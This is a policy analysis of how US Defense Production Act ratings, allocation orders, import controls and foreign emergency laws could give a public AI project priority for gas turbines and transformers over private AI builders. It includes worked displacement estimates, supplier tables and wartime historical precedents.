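
At most $408 million would be left for everything else, including a Texas oil refinery whose share the administration has not announced. Mitsubishi alone plans to spend more than that to expand turbine production. The remaining money could support a few suppliers but not end the equipment shortage.

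### Which departments can use the powers

The president has delegated most rating decisions, so he rarely has to sign each one. The Commerce Department handles most industrial goods, and the Energy Department handles energy. Until 2026, the Energy Department could decide that equipment was critical and essential under section 101(c), but Commerce had to make the other findings before a project received a rating.

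The White House's March 13 order, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), allowed the Energy Department to use section 101(c) independently. It also confirmed that department heads don't need to ask the president before using a power he has already delegated. In *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), the law firm Covington suggests that control of energy-related industrial policy could gradually move from Commerce to the Energy Department, with important effects on grid equipment and power for AI data centers.

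A second White House order with the same title, signed on September 8, gave the Interior Department similar powers. Interior, Commerce and Energy can now each use section 101(c) without the others' consent. Interior, which manages oil, gas and other resources on federal land, can also use section 101(a) for forms of energy within its purview. If Interior and the Energy Department disagree over energy, the dispute goes first to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body. The National Security Council also takes part if the dispute involves military operations or defense infrastructure.

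The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), published on December 4, sets out the procedure for the new powers and copies the Energy Department's rules with minor changes. It took effect on publication, followed by 60 days for public comment. A turbine maker could now receive DO-rated orders backed by two different energy agencies and due in the same month. The maker would schedule them under the usual rules unless the agencies agreed otherwise.

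If more agencies are involved, any of them might be able to help a government favor one public AI project. But they might also give priority ratings to turbine orders for gas fields, refineries or utilities, and those orders would rank equally with the project's own.

### Expiry and proposed reforms

Most of the DPA is temporary. Those provisions lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress later restored them until September 30, 2026. The stopgap bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends them only to December 11, 2026. The bill also extends a cybersecurity law to that date, and *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap is keeping that law in force until then. The DPA extension therefore almost certainly took effect too. Unless Congress extends the act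 again, most of its powers will expire a week after Interior published its rules.

A lapse would not cancel existing rated orders. Haynes Boone explains that companies must keep carrying out these orders and that section 707 still protects the companies from lawsuits. This matters for turbines because one ordered before the lapse might not be delivered for several years. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, though they can arguably still place rated orders under some framework contracts that already carry a rating.

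Energy equipment may be a further exception. Under a 1975 law, quoted in a note to the U.S. Code, section 101(c) as it stood that year remains in force after the DPA expires unless Congress expressly ends it. That version covered materials and equipment but not services, so after December 11 the government might still be able to put a priority rating on an order for a power station turbine, but not on a contract to install it. The government would have to show that the turbine would help maximize energy supplies, so this power would be of little use for banning private data centers.

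Congress is also considering permanent changes through the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), which would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

The bill would let the president use Title I priority powers only in response to a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. He can now use them whenever he considers it necessary for national defense. The bill would also raise the limit on unspent money that the DPA's fund can carry from year to year, from $750 million to $2 billion, which would make it easier to pay for large factory projects.

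The emergency requirement would not necessarily stop a government from rating turbines for a public AI project. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and officials could argue that a new power station responds to it. They would have more trouble using that emergency to justify keeping turbines from private power plants, and the president might have to declare an emergency over private AI itself to do so.

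## Which buyers lose when a government moves one order ahead

A turbine maker with a full schedule can fill a government's order early only by delaying another buyer's. Displacement is the delay or loss that other buyers suffer. Government allocation holds back private AI only if enough of the displacement falls on private AI builders. A priority rating gives the government little control over that, because it determines which order goes first but lets the maker choose which others to move.

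### How one order delays the rest

Suppose a maker ships 20 GW of turbines a year. Private AI builders hold 30% of the slots, or 6 GW, and utilities, factories and everyone else hold the other 14 GW. The government then places rated orders for 5 GW, all due in the same year, which leaves 15 GW for unrated orders. If the maker cuts every unrated customer by the same proportion, private AI builders get 4.5 GW instead of 6 GW:

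deliveries to private AI = AI share × (output − rated orders) = 0.3 × (20 − 5) = 4.5 GW

The other buyers get 10.5 GW instead of 14 GW. For each gigawatt the public project takes, private AI builders lose 0.3 GW and everyone else loses 0.7 GW.

Most of this loss is a delay. The maker still owes its unrated customers 5 GW, and building it takes a quarter of the next year's output. That pushes 5 GW of the next year's work into the year after, and so on. Every later order slips by about three months:

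5 GW ÷ 20 GW a year = 0.25 years

A single round of rated orders therefore leaves private AI builders three months behind. The delay grows only if the government places new rated orders every year. The table shows the total number of turbines that private AI builders would have received by the end of each year.

| By the end of | No rated orders | 5 GW rated in year 1 only | 5 GW rated every year |
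|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6 GW | 4.5 GW | 4.5 GW |
| Year 2 | 12 GW | 10.5 GW | 9 GW |
| Year 3 | 18 GW | 16.5 GW | 13.5 GW |

If the rated orders continued, a turbine due at the end of the third year would arrive a full year late.

The delay affects fewer buyers if the public project already has a place in the queue. Suppose its turbines were due in 2031 and a rating moved them up to 2029. Orders due between those dates would slip, but orders due after 2031 would arrive on time because the maker had already planned to build the project's turbines before them.

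An off-grid campus needs about 1.4 GW of heavy-duty turbines per gigawatt of load, so the 5 GW would power about 3.6 GW of public computing. The 1.5 GW that private builders were missing would have powered about one large campus. The project would therefore gain on private AI mainly by adding its own computing, and only a little by slowing its competitors.

### Why an allocation order reaches further

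If the maker divided its remaining turbines evenly among its other buyers, private AI builders would receive none only if rated orders took its entire output. The public project would have to take 20 GW of turbines a year, enough for about 14 GW of computing, and every utility would lose its turbines too.

An allocation order could bar the 6 GW directly. The table pairs that order with the same 5 GW rating for the public project and compares the combination with the other options.

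| Government action | Public project | Private AI builders | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 GW | 6 GW | 14 GW |
| 5 GW of rated orders | 5 GW | 4.5 GW | 10.5 GW |
| The same, plus ratings for 10 GW of other buyers' orders | 5 GW | 3 GW | 12 GW |
| 20 GW of rated orders | 20 GW | 0 GW | 0 GW |
| 5 GW of rated orders and a bar on private AI | 5 GW | 0 GW | 15 GW |

With the bar in place, other buyers would get 1 GW more than if the government had done nothing. Utilities that opposed a large priority rating might therefore support an allocation order, even though it is much harder to justify legally.

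The third row shows an intermediate case, in which the government also rates 10 GW of the other buyers' orders and those turbines keep their delivery dates. That would leave 5 GW for the remaining 10 GW of unrated orders. Private AI builders hold 6 GW of those orders and would get 3 GW, half of what they were due. If the government rated all 14 GW of the other buyers' orders, private AI builders would get 1 GW.

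A government could limit private AI's access to turbines and transformers without naming AI, by giving priority ratings to power stations, factories and military sites one program at a time. Each program would have to qualify, but a utility's power station could do so as energy construction. However, private AI builders could seek ratings for their own gas plants on the same grounds, and some of the protected utilities would be buying turbines to serve data centers.

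### The same sums for GE Vernova

GE Vernova's output fits the example well. GE Vernova (2026) expected to reach a rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter and aimed for 30 GW in 2030. The share that private AI builders hold is harder to establish.

According to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), the company has about 100 buyers of gas equipment in 25 countries, and data-center operators make up 20% of them. That counts customers, and one customer may have ordered twenty turbines while another ordered one. Particle News' *GE Vernova Beats on Revenue, Reaffirms Outlook as Orders Jump* reports that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, held about a third of paid reservations in late 2025. If they still hold a third of the 63 GW of reservations and none of the firm orders, their share of the whole 116 GW is 18%:

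63 GW ÷ 3 = 21 GW, and 21 ÷ 116 = 18%

A range of 20% to one third is therefore reasonable for the share of turbines that data-center companies hold in their own names. The next table is based on a hypothetical public project of four one-gigawatt campuses, each with its own gas plant. At four turbines per campus, the project needs 16 turbines with a total capacity of 5.6 GW.

| Yearly output | Private AI share | Due to private AI | Delivered | Shortfall | Delay to later orders |
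|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GW | 20% | 4.0 GW | 2.9 GW | 1.1 GW | 3.4 months |
| 20 GW | One third | 6.7 GW | 4.8 GW | 1.9 GW | 3.4 months |
| 30 GW | 20% | 6.0 GW | 4.9 GW | 1.1 GW | 2.2 months |
| 30 GW | One third | 10.0 GW | 8.1 GW | 1.9 GW | 2.2 months |

The shortfall in gigawatts depends on the size of the rated order and the private AI share, so it stays the same as output grows. But the delay gets shorter, because a faster factory makes up the lost work sooner. The same order placed in 2030 would cause about a third less delay.

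A smaller public project would barely affect other buyers. A one-gigawatt campus would take 1.4 GW of turbines, which is 26 days of production at 20 GW a year. Construction projects lose that much time for many reasons, and a builder whose gas pipeline or buildings were running late wouldn't notice the delay.

These figures also assume that the government takes all its turbines from one maker. If it split the order among GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, the total shortfall would be similar, but each maker's customers would wait less.

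### Which customers the maker would push back

A maker would be unlikely to delay every customer equally. If private AI builders bear a share *d* of the displacement, they receive:

deliveries to private AI = 6 GW − (*d* × 5 GW)

In the original example, the result ranges from almost no effect to an almost complete stop.

| Private AI builders' share of the displacement | They receive | Other buyers receive | Rated orders needed to stop private AI |
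|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 GW | 9.5 GW | More than the maker's whole output except for the last few slots |
| 30% (even) | 4.5 GW | 10.5 GW | 20 GW |
| 60% | 3 GW | 12 GW | 10 GW |
| 100% | 1 GW | 14 GW | 6 GW |

A maker can only swap turbines of the same or a similar model between buyers, so who loses depends partly on which model the government orders. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that 15 of the 52 heavy-duty turbines GE Vernova sold in the second quarter were from its largest class, the HA. A rated order for HA turbines would mostly delay other HA buyers, who tend to be building big combined-cycle plants for the grid. It would have less effect on buyers of aeroderivatives, which several off-grid AI campuses use. If the government instead placed a rated order for aeroderivatives for its own campus, more of the delay would fall on private AI builders.

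Much of the rest depends on the maker's commercial interests. The law protects a maker from damages when a rated order makes it late on other orders, so it can choose which customers to delay based on their long-term value. ServerNews reports that services account for $93 billion of GE Vernova's $197 billion backlog, which gives the company a reason to avoid delaying a utility that will pay for decades of maintenance.

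The big AI companies are valuable customers too. GE Vernova earns about $300 million in revenue for each gigawatt of data-center capacity it serves, according to Turbomachinery Magazine, and chief executive Scott Strazik thinks new electrical products could double or triple that. Small buyers with a single turbine on order, such as a city-owned utility or a chemical plant, probably have the least influence. If the manufacturer can choose which orders to delay, it might well put more than an even share of the delay on them.

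But if the maker delayed its newest orders first, private AI builders would bear more than their share of the delays, because many of them joined the queue late. The same would happen if it delayed reservations before signed orders, as long as data-center companies still held a larger share of the reservations than of the signed orders.

Some customers would also give up. A shortage has already caused this without any government order. CRE Daily's *Gas Turbine Shortage Threatens Data Center Power Plans* reports that the French energy company Engie dropped large gas plants in Texas, citing "equipment procurement constraints." Each cancellation lets the buyers behind it move up. Buyers with thin profits or an alternative to gas are the most likely to cancel, while AI companies can wait or pay more. A long shortage could therefore leave private AI builders with a larger share of the queue than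 they started with.

### The cost to utilities, factories and foreign buyers

Under even sharing, the 5 GW rating leaves other buyers with 3.5 GW less in the first year. If all of that were meant for American power stations, it would equal about 0.3% of the country's roughly 1,250 GW of generating capacity. That is a small share nationally, but a utility whose only new plant arrives three months late might have to get through a summer without it.

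A utility whose turbine is delayed can keep an old coal or gas plant open, buy power from neighboring utilities, or make new customers wait for a connection. The first two options raise costs for households. The third often affects data centers, because they are the largest new customers and a utility can't disconnect existing homes to make room for them. Delaying a utility's turbine may therefore slow private AI, although the effect wouldn't appear in any turbine maker's order book.

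Factories use gas turbines for more than electricity. Turbomachinery Magazine lists plants that liquefy natural gas for export as one of the main sources of demand, and those plants use turbines to drive compressors. Many chemical plants and refineries use the exhaust heat to make steam. These plants can't simply buy power from the grid while they wait for a turbine. Airlines could lose as well, because jet engines need blades from the same foundries.

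Foreign customers make up much of the queue. Jaffe reports that GE Vernova's second-quarter orders and reservations came from countries including the United States, Brazil and Qatar. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that the company is also in active talks in Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Mexico.

The frequency of each country's grid affects who would lose. Brazil, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Mexico use 60 hertz, as the United States does, so a large turbine meant for one of them could go to an American campus. Qatar uses 50 hertz, so its large turbines couldn't. A rating for an American project would therefore hurt other American buyers and buyers in other 60-hertz countries. Harm to Taiwan would be a problem because its factories, which depend on the island's power stations, make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that a public AI project would need.

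Displacing foreign buyers could suit a government that cared mainly about domestic electricity prices. But it would not slow American AI companies, and the countries that lost turbines might be the ones the government wanted as partners in an international project.

### When a power company's turbine serves a data center

A buyer's name doesn't reliably show who will use the power. The Kilby project in west Texas is a planned 2.67 GW gas plant beside a Microsoft data center. According to Argus Media, Joulent is developing it with the oil company Chevron, and a Chevron subsidiary will sell the electricity to the data center under a 20-year contract. If each gigawatt of load requires 1.4 GW of turbines, a plant of this size could power about 1.9 GW of computing.

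Indirect purchases like this raise private AI's true share of output. If a quarter of the other buyers' 14 GW will power private AI data centers, that adds 3.5 GW and raises the private AI share from 6 GW to 9.5 GW, or 47.5% of output. Private AI would then lose about 2.4 GW to the 5 GW rating instead of 1.5 GW, so a rating would be a stronger check on private AI than the order book suggests.

An allocation order would work worse. If it barred sales only to companies that run data centers, it would stop the 6 GW but not the 3.5 GW. More than a third of the turbine capacity meant for private AI would still be sold, and AI companies could arrange for more to be sold the same way.

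Officials could easily trace the power from a plant like Kilby, which stands next to its customer and has a single long contract. Power that travels through the grid is much harder to trace. A utility with an old 1 GW plant that serves a town could order a new 1 GW plant, truthfully tell the government that the turbines are for the town, and then sell the old plant's output to a data center.

A rule against this would have to cover the utility's total sales to data centers, whichever plant the power came from. The government would then be controlling electricity, which equipment control was meant to avoid.

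### Resale and disguise

A displaced AI builder can also buy a slot in the queue from a failed project or a speculator. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints* describes a surge in turbines available for resale.

AI builders can usually outbid a utility because delay costs them so much more. A company that rents out AI computing earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, so a three-month delay costs it $2.5–3 billion in revenue. A utility waiting for a 1 GW plant that runs at 60% of its maximum on average would have to replace 1.3 million MWh over the same three months:

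1,000 MW × 0.6 × 2,190 hours ≈ 1.3 million MWh

Assuming replacement power costs $30 more per MWh, the delay would cost the utility about $39 million. The AI builder could pay ten times that for the utility's place in line and still be much better off. A regulator might stop the sale if the utility needed the plant to supply its customers reliably, but an independent power producer would be freer to sell.

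In the worked example, private AI builders who lost 1.5 GW could buy 1.5 GW of slots from other customers. That would bring them back to 6 GW and leave the other buyers with 9 GW, so the whole 5 GW loss caused by the rating would fall on companies that had nothing to do with AI. The government would have made private AI more expensive without slowing it down.

The main obstacle to such a sale is that the maker would rather resell the slot at today's higher price than let the customer do so. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova's prices for new gas equipment orders have risen more than 20% since the fourth quarter of 2025, and that the company expects its average price per kilowatt for 2026 to be almost 50% higher than in 2025. An AI builder could still get the slot by buying it from the maker at the new price instead of from the old customer.

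An allocation order could forbid these sales, so builders would have to hide who was buying. Contracts that would let them do so are already common. Project Finance International's *Changing Market for Powering US Data Centres* describes how power companies and data-center developers work out who keeps a turbine reservation and who pays if the project ends. They do this for ordinary commercial reasons, but the same contract would also let a power company hold the reservation without revealing the AI builder.

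Builders would have several other ways to disguise an order:

- A developer could order turbines for an industrial park and find a data-center tenant after delivery.
- A cloud company could describe a campus as ordinary business computing and install AI chips later.
- A contractor for the public AI project could order more turbines than the public work needed and use the rest for its own customers.

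The last of these matters most if the government hires large AI companies to build its campuses, because it would then be giving priority turbines to the same companies it wanted to hold back. The government would need to meter the power each part of a campus used and keep ownership of the turbines, or at least the right to move them.

Large turbines are hard to hide. A heavy-duty machine needs a foundation, a gas pipeline and an emissions permit, so officials could inspect the site before releasing the turbine. They could also bar its owner, and any later owners, from using it for private AI for, say, ten years. Small truck-mounted units would be much harder to track.

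An allocation order could limit private AI builders more than a rating would, even if they got around part of it. Under the 5 GW rating with even sharing, they would receive 4.5 GW. To get as much under a ban, they would have to recover three-quarters of the 6 GW it took from them. If they recovered half, they would get 3 GW. This comparison leaves out the plants that power companies were already building for them, and including those would reduce the ban's advantage over the rating.

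On this evidence, a rating alone puts only part of the loss on private AI builders, and resale could remove most of that part. The assumption that they would bear the loss is fairly sound if an allocation order applies all the way to the turbine's final user, but weak under any lesser measure.

### American controls in the 1940s and 1950s

The United States has ranked and rationed power equipment and materials before. It did so to supply weapons programs, not to hold back a particular industry, but the effects on other buyers are still informative.

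During the Second World War, the War Production Board controlled which orders American factories filled first. *War Production in 1944* describes its powers to set priorities, allocate goods and requisition them. Turbines, generators and transformers were among the scarce products. Kroneberg, writing about utilities in the American Southwest, describes a shortage of the materials and factory space needed to make generators, transformers and wire. Meanwhile, electricity generation in Arizona, California and Nevada rose by about 60%, from 14.4 billion kWh in 1941 to an estimated 23 billion in 1944.

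Utilities were getting less new capacity than they had planned even before the board took over in January 1942. In 1941 they planned to add about 3.1 million kW of generating capacity and fell short by 600,000 kW, or 19%. The causes included heavy demand on turbine makers for other products and shortages of materials and labor. The shortfall is similar in size to the loss in the worked example, where other buyers lose 25% of their deliveries in the first year, but priorities explain only some of the 1941 shortfall.

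The damage was limited because utilities had plenty of spare capacity. Their reserve at the end of 1941 was more than 9 million kW, 15 times the shortfall, and they were linking their networks so that one region could help another. Albion Alumni's *Electrical Power*, a short web history, reports that American electricity output rose 73% from 1939 to 1944 and that the country never had to ration power. It is a thin source for such a broad claim about rationing, but the large reserve makes the claim believable. The same loss would do more damage today to utilities with less spare capacity.

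The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was the wartime program most like a public AI project. It was a secret government effort to develop a new technology quickly, and it depended on priority ratings for its supplies. Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program*, the project's own history of those ratings, says that the project's pace depended on them to a great extent and that officials tried to minimize interference with other important war programs. The officials who wrote the history had an obvious interest in making the second claim, so the history is a poor guide to what competing programs lost.

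The history describes a "gradual inflation of priorities." As more programs received high ratings, each rating was worth less, and the project had to keep seeking better ones. Its routine orders were first rated AA-3 and reached AA-1 in July 1944, while it kept the higher AAA rating for emergencies. The same could happen to a public AI project's DO rating if utilities, refineries and military bases received ratings too.

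The War Production Board responded by allocating quantities as well as ranking orders. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, it divided steel, copper and aluminum among government programs every quarter, so that the orders it approved would roughly match the metal available. This required a large staff and detailed reports from manufacturers across the economy. The same approach would be easier for gas turbines, because three companies make most of the large ones, but not for transformers.

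During the Korean War, the government imposed a smaller version of these controls under the newly passed Defense Production Act. The Interior Department set up the Defense Electric Power Administration in January 1951 and closed it in June 1953. According to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, the agency allocated critical materials to electric utilities and oversaw the expansion of the power industry. It controlled the materials that went into power stations more than the finished turbines.

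Utilities still ran short, mainly of structural steel. Time's *Short Circuit* reports the agency's warning that, without more materials, the country would be 4 million kW short by the end of 1953, equal to 5% of its generating capacity. The agency also expected periodic power stoppages for industries in many regions. It was trying to get more steel for utilities, so its forecasts may have been high.

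According to BusinessWeek's *Electric Expansion Needs a Boost* (1952), a government committee agreed that the power industry should get its materials in full and on time, but even if officials followed its advice in January 1952, results would not come until 1953. Steel is only the first step in building a power station, so reallocating it took a long time to affect who had electricity.

The defense program of the early 1950s is a limited comparison for AI because its scarce material was steel, which weapons factories, railroads and builders all wanted, while a turbine has far fewer possible buyers. But rearmament also took steel from the power stations that the new weapons factories needed. A public AI campus that drew its power from the grid could similarly delay its own utility's turbines, unless the government gave those orders a priority rating too.

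## Which governments can reach the factories

The United States could equip a large public AI project mostly from domestic plants. Keeping turbines and transformers away from private AI builders would be much harder. American buyers import about 80% of their large power transformers, and two of the three leading turbine makers do most of their manufacturing in Germany and Japan, where a US priority rating has no legal force.

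### Where the equipment comes from

A government can normally give orders only to businesses on its own territory, so a plant's location matters more than its owner's nationality. The table lists the main plants of the largest suppliers.

| Equipment | Company and home country | Main plants |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbines | GE Vernova, United States | Greenville, South Carolina; Belfort, France |
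| | Siemens Energy, Germany | Berlin |
| | Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Japan | Takasago, Japan; Savannah, Georgia |
| | Doosan Enerbility, South Korea | Changwon, South Korea |
| Large power transformers | Hitachi Energy, Switzerland (Japanese parent) | Virginia; Quebec; Sweden; Germany |
| | Siemens Energy, Germany | Germany; Austria; North Carolina from 2027 |
| | HD Hyundai Electric, South Korea | Ulsan, South Korea; Alabama |
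| | Hyosung Heavy Industries, South Korea | Changwon, South Korea; Tennessee |
| Electrical steel | Cleveland-Cliffs, United States | Pennsylvania |
| | Nippon Steel and JFE, Japan | Japan |
| | POSCO, South Korea | Pohang, South Korea |
| | Thyssenkrupp, Germany | Germany; France |
| | Baosteel, China | China |

US law fully covers Hitachi Energy's Virginia plant, even though the company's head office is in Zurich and its owner is in Tokyo. GE Vernova is an American company with a plant in Belfort that is under French law.

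Three of the four companies that cast most of the West's turbine blades and vanes are American, and the fourth, Doncasters, is British. US officials could therefore slow foreign turbine production by restricting exports of castings under export-control laws, which are separate from the Defense Production Act. Germany and Japan could retaliate by withholding forged parts or electrical steel, which American factories also need.

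### What a US rating can do to a foreign company

Foreign-owned plants in the United States must also accept rated orders. The Code of Federal Regulations applies this duty to any "person," which it defines to include every corporation, regardless of who owns it. HD Hyundai's Alabama factory would have the same duty as an American-owned one.

The parent company in Ulsan would have no such duty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special Priorities Assistance* states that ratings have "no legal authority outside of the United States." If the Alabama factory needed a core from South Korea, it would put the rating on that purchase too, but the Korean supplier could treat the purchase as an ordinary order. The transformer would be late unless the factory had a suitable core in stock.

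One imported disc can delay a turbine that is otherwise American. US officials can move that turbine to the front of the line at Greenville but may still have to wait for a foreign forge to make the disc.

The US government can redirect imported equipment once an American seller holds it. Suppose Siemens Energy's US subsidiary has bought a Berlin-made turbine from its parent and is storing it in Texas for an AI company. A rated order could require the subsidiary to divert the turbine to another buyer. If the German parent had instead sold it directly to the AI company, that company could refuse a rated order because it had bought the turbine for its own use. Foreign makers could therefore protect their customers to some extent by selling to them directly rather than through US subsidiaries.

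It is less clear whether the US government can reach GE Vernova's plant in Belfort, France. A rated order to the American parent doesn't have to specify where the turbine is made, so the company might fill it from Belfort if that was quicker. But the DPA protects a company from damages only under US law. A customer whose Belfort turbine was delayed by the order could still sue in France, which gives GE Vernova a reason to fill the order from Greenville instead.

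### Agreements to help each other's defense orders

The Department of War can ask for priority abroad through security-of-supply arrangements, in which two governments agree to help each other fill defense orders. It lists Germany, Japan and South Korea among its partners. Some partner countries also have a code of conduct under which companies volunteer to make every reasonable effort to put American defense orders first, but the department lists no code for Germany, Japan or South Korea.

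For a Takasago turbine, the department would therefore have to ask Japan's defense ministry to ask Mitsubishi for priority. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *DOD, Japan MOD Sign Technology and Security of Supply Arrangements* (2023) describes the Japanese arrangement as non-binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021) says all such arrangements are non-binding and warns that partners are more likely to disregard a non-binding promise in an emergency. It suggests that Congress could suspend partners that don't cooperate. For turbines, suspension might mean losing access to the country the United States needed.

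The arrangements cover orders for the American military, so a public AI project run by the Energy Department would need a defense contract to use them. Like a priority rating, they let the Pentagon ask Mitsubishi to fill the military's turbine order sooner, but not to stop selling to Microsoft.

### What other governments can order

The closest thing the European Union has to the Defense Production Act is its Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, adopted in 2024. The act excludes several groups of products, including semiconductors, fuels, electricity and defense goods. Turbines and transformers are not on the list of exclusions, so the act could cover them, but only after several steps:

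1. The Council, which represents the member governments, activates the emergency mode and lists the equipment as relevant to the crisis.
2. The European Commission finds a severe and persistent shortage that it can't relieve in other ways.
3. The Commission shows, with data, that priority is indispensable to keep vital services or economic activity going in the EU.
4. The Commission sends the manufacturer a request, which the manufacturer is free to refuse.

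A utility facing blackouts might meet the third condition. An AI campus in Texas would not, and even a European one would struggle.

Siemens Energy would also have good reason to refuse the request, even though the price would have to reflect what it gave up elsewhere. If it accepted, the request would take precedence over its existing contracts, but it would be protected from damages only on contracts under the law of an EU country. A customer in Texas whose contract was under New York law could still sue. Siemens Energy could also be fined if it accepted and then broke the terms deliberately or through gross negligence. An older German law lets the government direct production and deliveries for defense purposes, but mainly in a military crisis.

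Under Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, the government designates critical products and gives mostly financial support to companies that expand production, build up stocks or find new suppliers. In early 2024 the list had twelve groups of products, including semiconductors, batteries, natural gas and aircraft parts, but not power-station turbines or large transformers. Adding them would make Mitsubishi eligible for subsidies, but it wouldn't let officials decide who got the next turbine. Japan does have a 1973 law for emergencies that affect daily life, which it used in 2020 to make manufacturers sell masks to the government. Applying that law to turbines for AI would be a considerable stretch.

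South Korea has a stronger formal power. Its price-stability law allows the government to direct production, deliveries and exports of a scarce product for up to five months, and officials used it for masks in 2020. That is enough time to redirect transformers that are nearly finished, but not to control a factory schedule that runs for years.

None of these laws was written to restrain a foreign industry. A host government that wanted to help would probably find it easier to negotiate with its manufacturer or pass a new law than to use an emergency power.

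### The August 2026 order on foreign grid equipment

The United States can also control equipment at its border. On August 26, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14421, which some early commentary cites by its original number, 14420. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) covers substation transformers, generation turbines, high-voltage circuit breakers and backup generators.

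It is not a general ban on foreign equipment. The Secretary of Energy can block a purchase, import, transfer or installation only after finding two things:

- a Covered Foreign Entity, or a person it controls or has jurisdiction over, designed, made or supplied the equipment or one of its critical components, software or services; and
- the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, supply disruption or serious harm to the economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

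Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, are covered. The Secretary can add others whose conduct he considers detrimental to US security or foreign policy. He can also approve transactions with conditions, issue licenses, and publish lists of equipment and vendors that don't need individual review.

The order has had little direct effect so far. The Energy Department asked for comments in September and must publish its rules by about December 24 (McGuireWoods, *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System*, 2026). As of September, it had not named the covered countries and companies (Ampyx Cyber, *EO 14421 RFI*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) sees significant uncertainty for data-center developers, who now have to check the origin of transformers and other equipment more carefully. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry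 concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that companies support the aim but would prefer rules based on what equipment can do rather than where it comes from.

Licenses are the most promising way for a later government to use the order to ration equipment. Many transformers from friendly countries contain Chinese parts or software, which could bring them within the order. The Energy Department could then license imports for utilities and the public project while refusing them to private AI builders. But the order concerns risks from foreign suppliers, so if officials approved a transformer for a utility and refused the same model to an AI company, they would have trouble explaining why the supplier posed a greater risk in the second case.

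Off-grid campuses may also fall outside the order. It defines the bulk-power system as the interconnected transmission network and the generation that keeps that network reliable. A gas plant that serves one campus and never connects to the grid is arguably part of neither. The Energy Department could try to settle this in its rules, but a broad reading of the order would invite a lawsuit.

Blocking an import also doesn't give the equipment to anyone else in the United States. A transformer that can't enter the country goes to a foreign buyer, and the American company that wanted it looks for a domestic one. For illustration, assume that American buyers take 750 large transformers a year. At the 20% domestic share that RMI gives, American factories would supply 150 of them. New data centers need about 88 large substation transformers a year, so even if the government barred them from every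 imported unit, they could still fill that need by outbidding utilities for 59% of domestic production:

88 ÷ 150 = 59%

To hold them back, the government would need an allocation order for American factories as well as an import ban.

Any such control would have to outlast the president who imposed it. A similar order in May 2020 led to a list of six adversary countries, including China and Russia (POWER Magazine). The next administration suspended the order for 90 days on its first day in office (Department of Energy, 2021). A private builder facing a five-year wait for a turbine might reasonably expect the rules to change before delivery.

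### Chinese suppliers

China is the largest source of equipment that the United States and its allies don't control. It produces more transformers and electrical steel than any other country. POWER Magazine's *Executive Order 14421* (2026) describes the American grid as heavily dependent on foreign equipment, much of it Chinese.

Chinese turbine makers are weaker. Shanghai Electric, Dongfang Electric and Harbin Electric learned to build large turbines mostly through partnerships with Western and Japanese companies, and they have sold few in rich countries. Dongfang has developed its own 50 MW turbine, about the size of a Western aeroderivative, and has begun to export it.

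The United States could keep Chinese power equipment away from American sites fairly easily. In 2019, even before the 2020 order, federal officials diverted a large Chinese transformer bound for a Colorado substation to a national laboratory. Keeping such equipment out of a campus in the Persian Gulf or Southeast Asia would be harder. An American AI company that couldn't get a turbine at home could rent computing there from a local operator, which could buy Chinese equipment. US export controls on AI chips would do more to prevent this than controls on power equipment.

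Chinese AI companies would lose nothing if allied governments took turbines from their own private data center builders. If the public project then failed to make up the difference, China would gain ground.

### A worked case: equipment for 5 GW

Consider a public program of five one-gigawatt campuses, all connected to the grid, with new gas power stations to supply them. Each campus needs three 350 MW turbines, three step-up transformers and five substation transformers. The program therefore needs:

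- 5 × 3 = 15 heavy-duty turbines, or 5.25 GW
- 5 × (3 + 5) = 40 large power transformers

We can estimate how much turbine capacity each country's factories produce in a year. We assume that 60% of GE Vernova's 20 GW is heavy-duty turbines from American plants, excluding its French output and its aeroderivatives, which gives the United States 12 GW. Siemens Energy's 35 large turbines a year, at 350 MW each, give Germany about 12 GW. Mitsubishi's estimated output gives Japan 4 GW. South Korea's output is small enough to ignore.

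For transformers, assume again that American buyers take 750 a year, 150 of them from domestic factories. If a third of the 600 imports come from Germany, Japan and South Korea, those countries add 200.

| | United States alone | With Germany, Japan and South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbines made each year | 12 GW | 28 GW |
| Share the program would take | 44% | 19% |
| Large transformers for American buyers each year | 150 | 350 |
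| Share the program would take | 27% | 11% |

The United States could direct all the final assembly by itself, but the turbines would take up more than five months of its heavy-duty production, or about eight months if American plants made only 8 GW a year. Spreading the orders over three years would considerably reduce the burden on other buyers. The main weakness is imported parts, whose delivery no US priority rating can speed up.

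The transformer estimate is probably too optimistic, because some American factories can't build 345 kV units or the 410 MVA step-up transformers. Steel should be less of a problem. If each of the 40 transformers needs 100 tons of core steel, the total is 4,000 tons, about a week's output for a mill that makes 200,000 tons a year.

Governments trying to restrict private builders could control only part of the supply at the factory. The three leading makers together produce about 40 GW of turbines a year. American heavy-duty plants account for 30% of that, and the four countries' plants together account for 70%. Most of the rest comes from France, Sweden and other countries, or consists of aeroderivatives. Of the large transformers that American buyers need, the United States could allocate 20% at the factory, and the four governments together could allocate 47%. Mexico, Canada, Austria and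 others would supply the rest. The US could stop those transformers at the border only if it found a legal basis for treating friendly countries' equipment as a threat.

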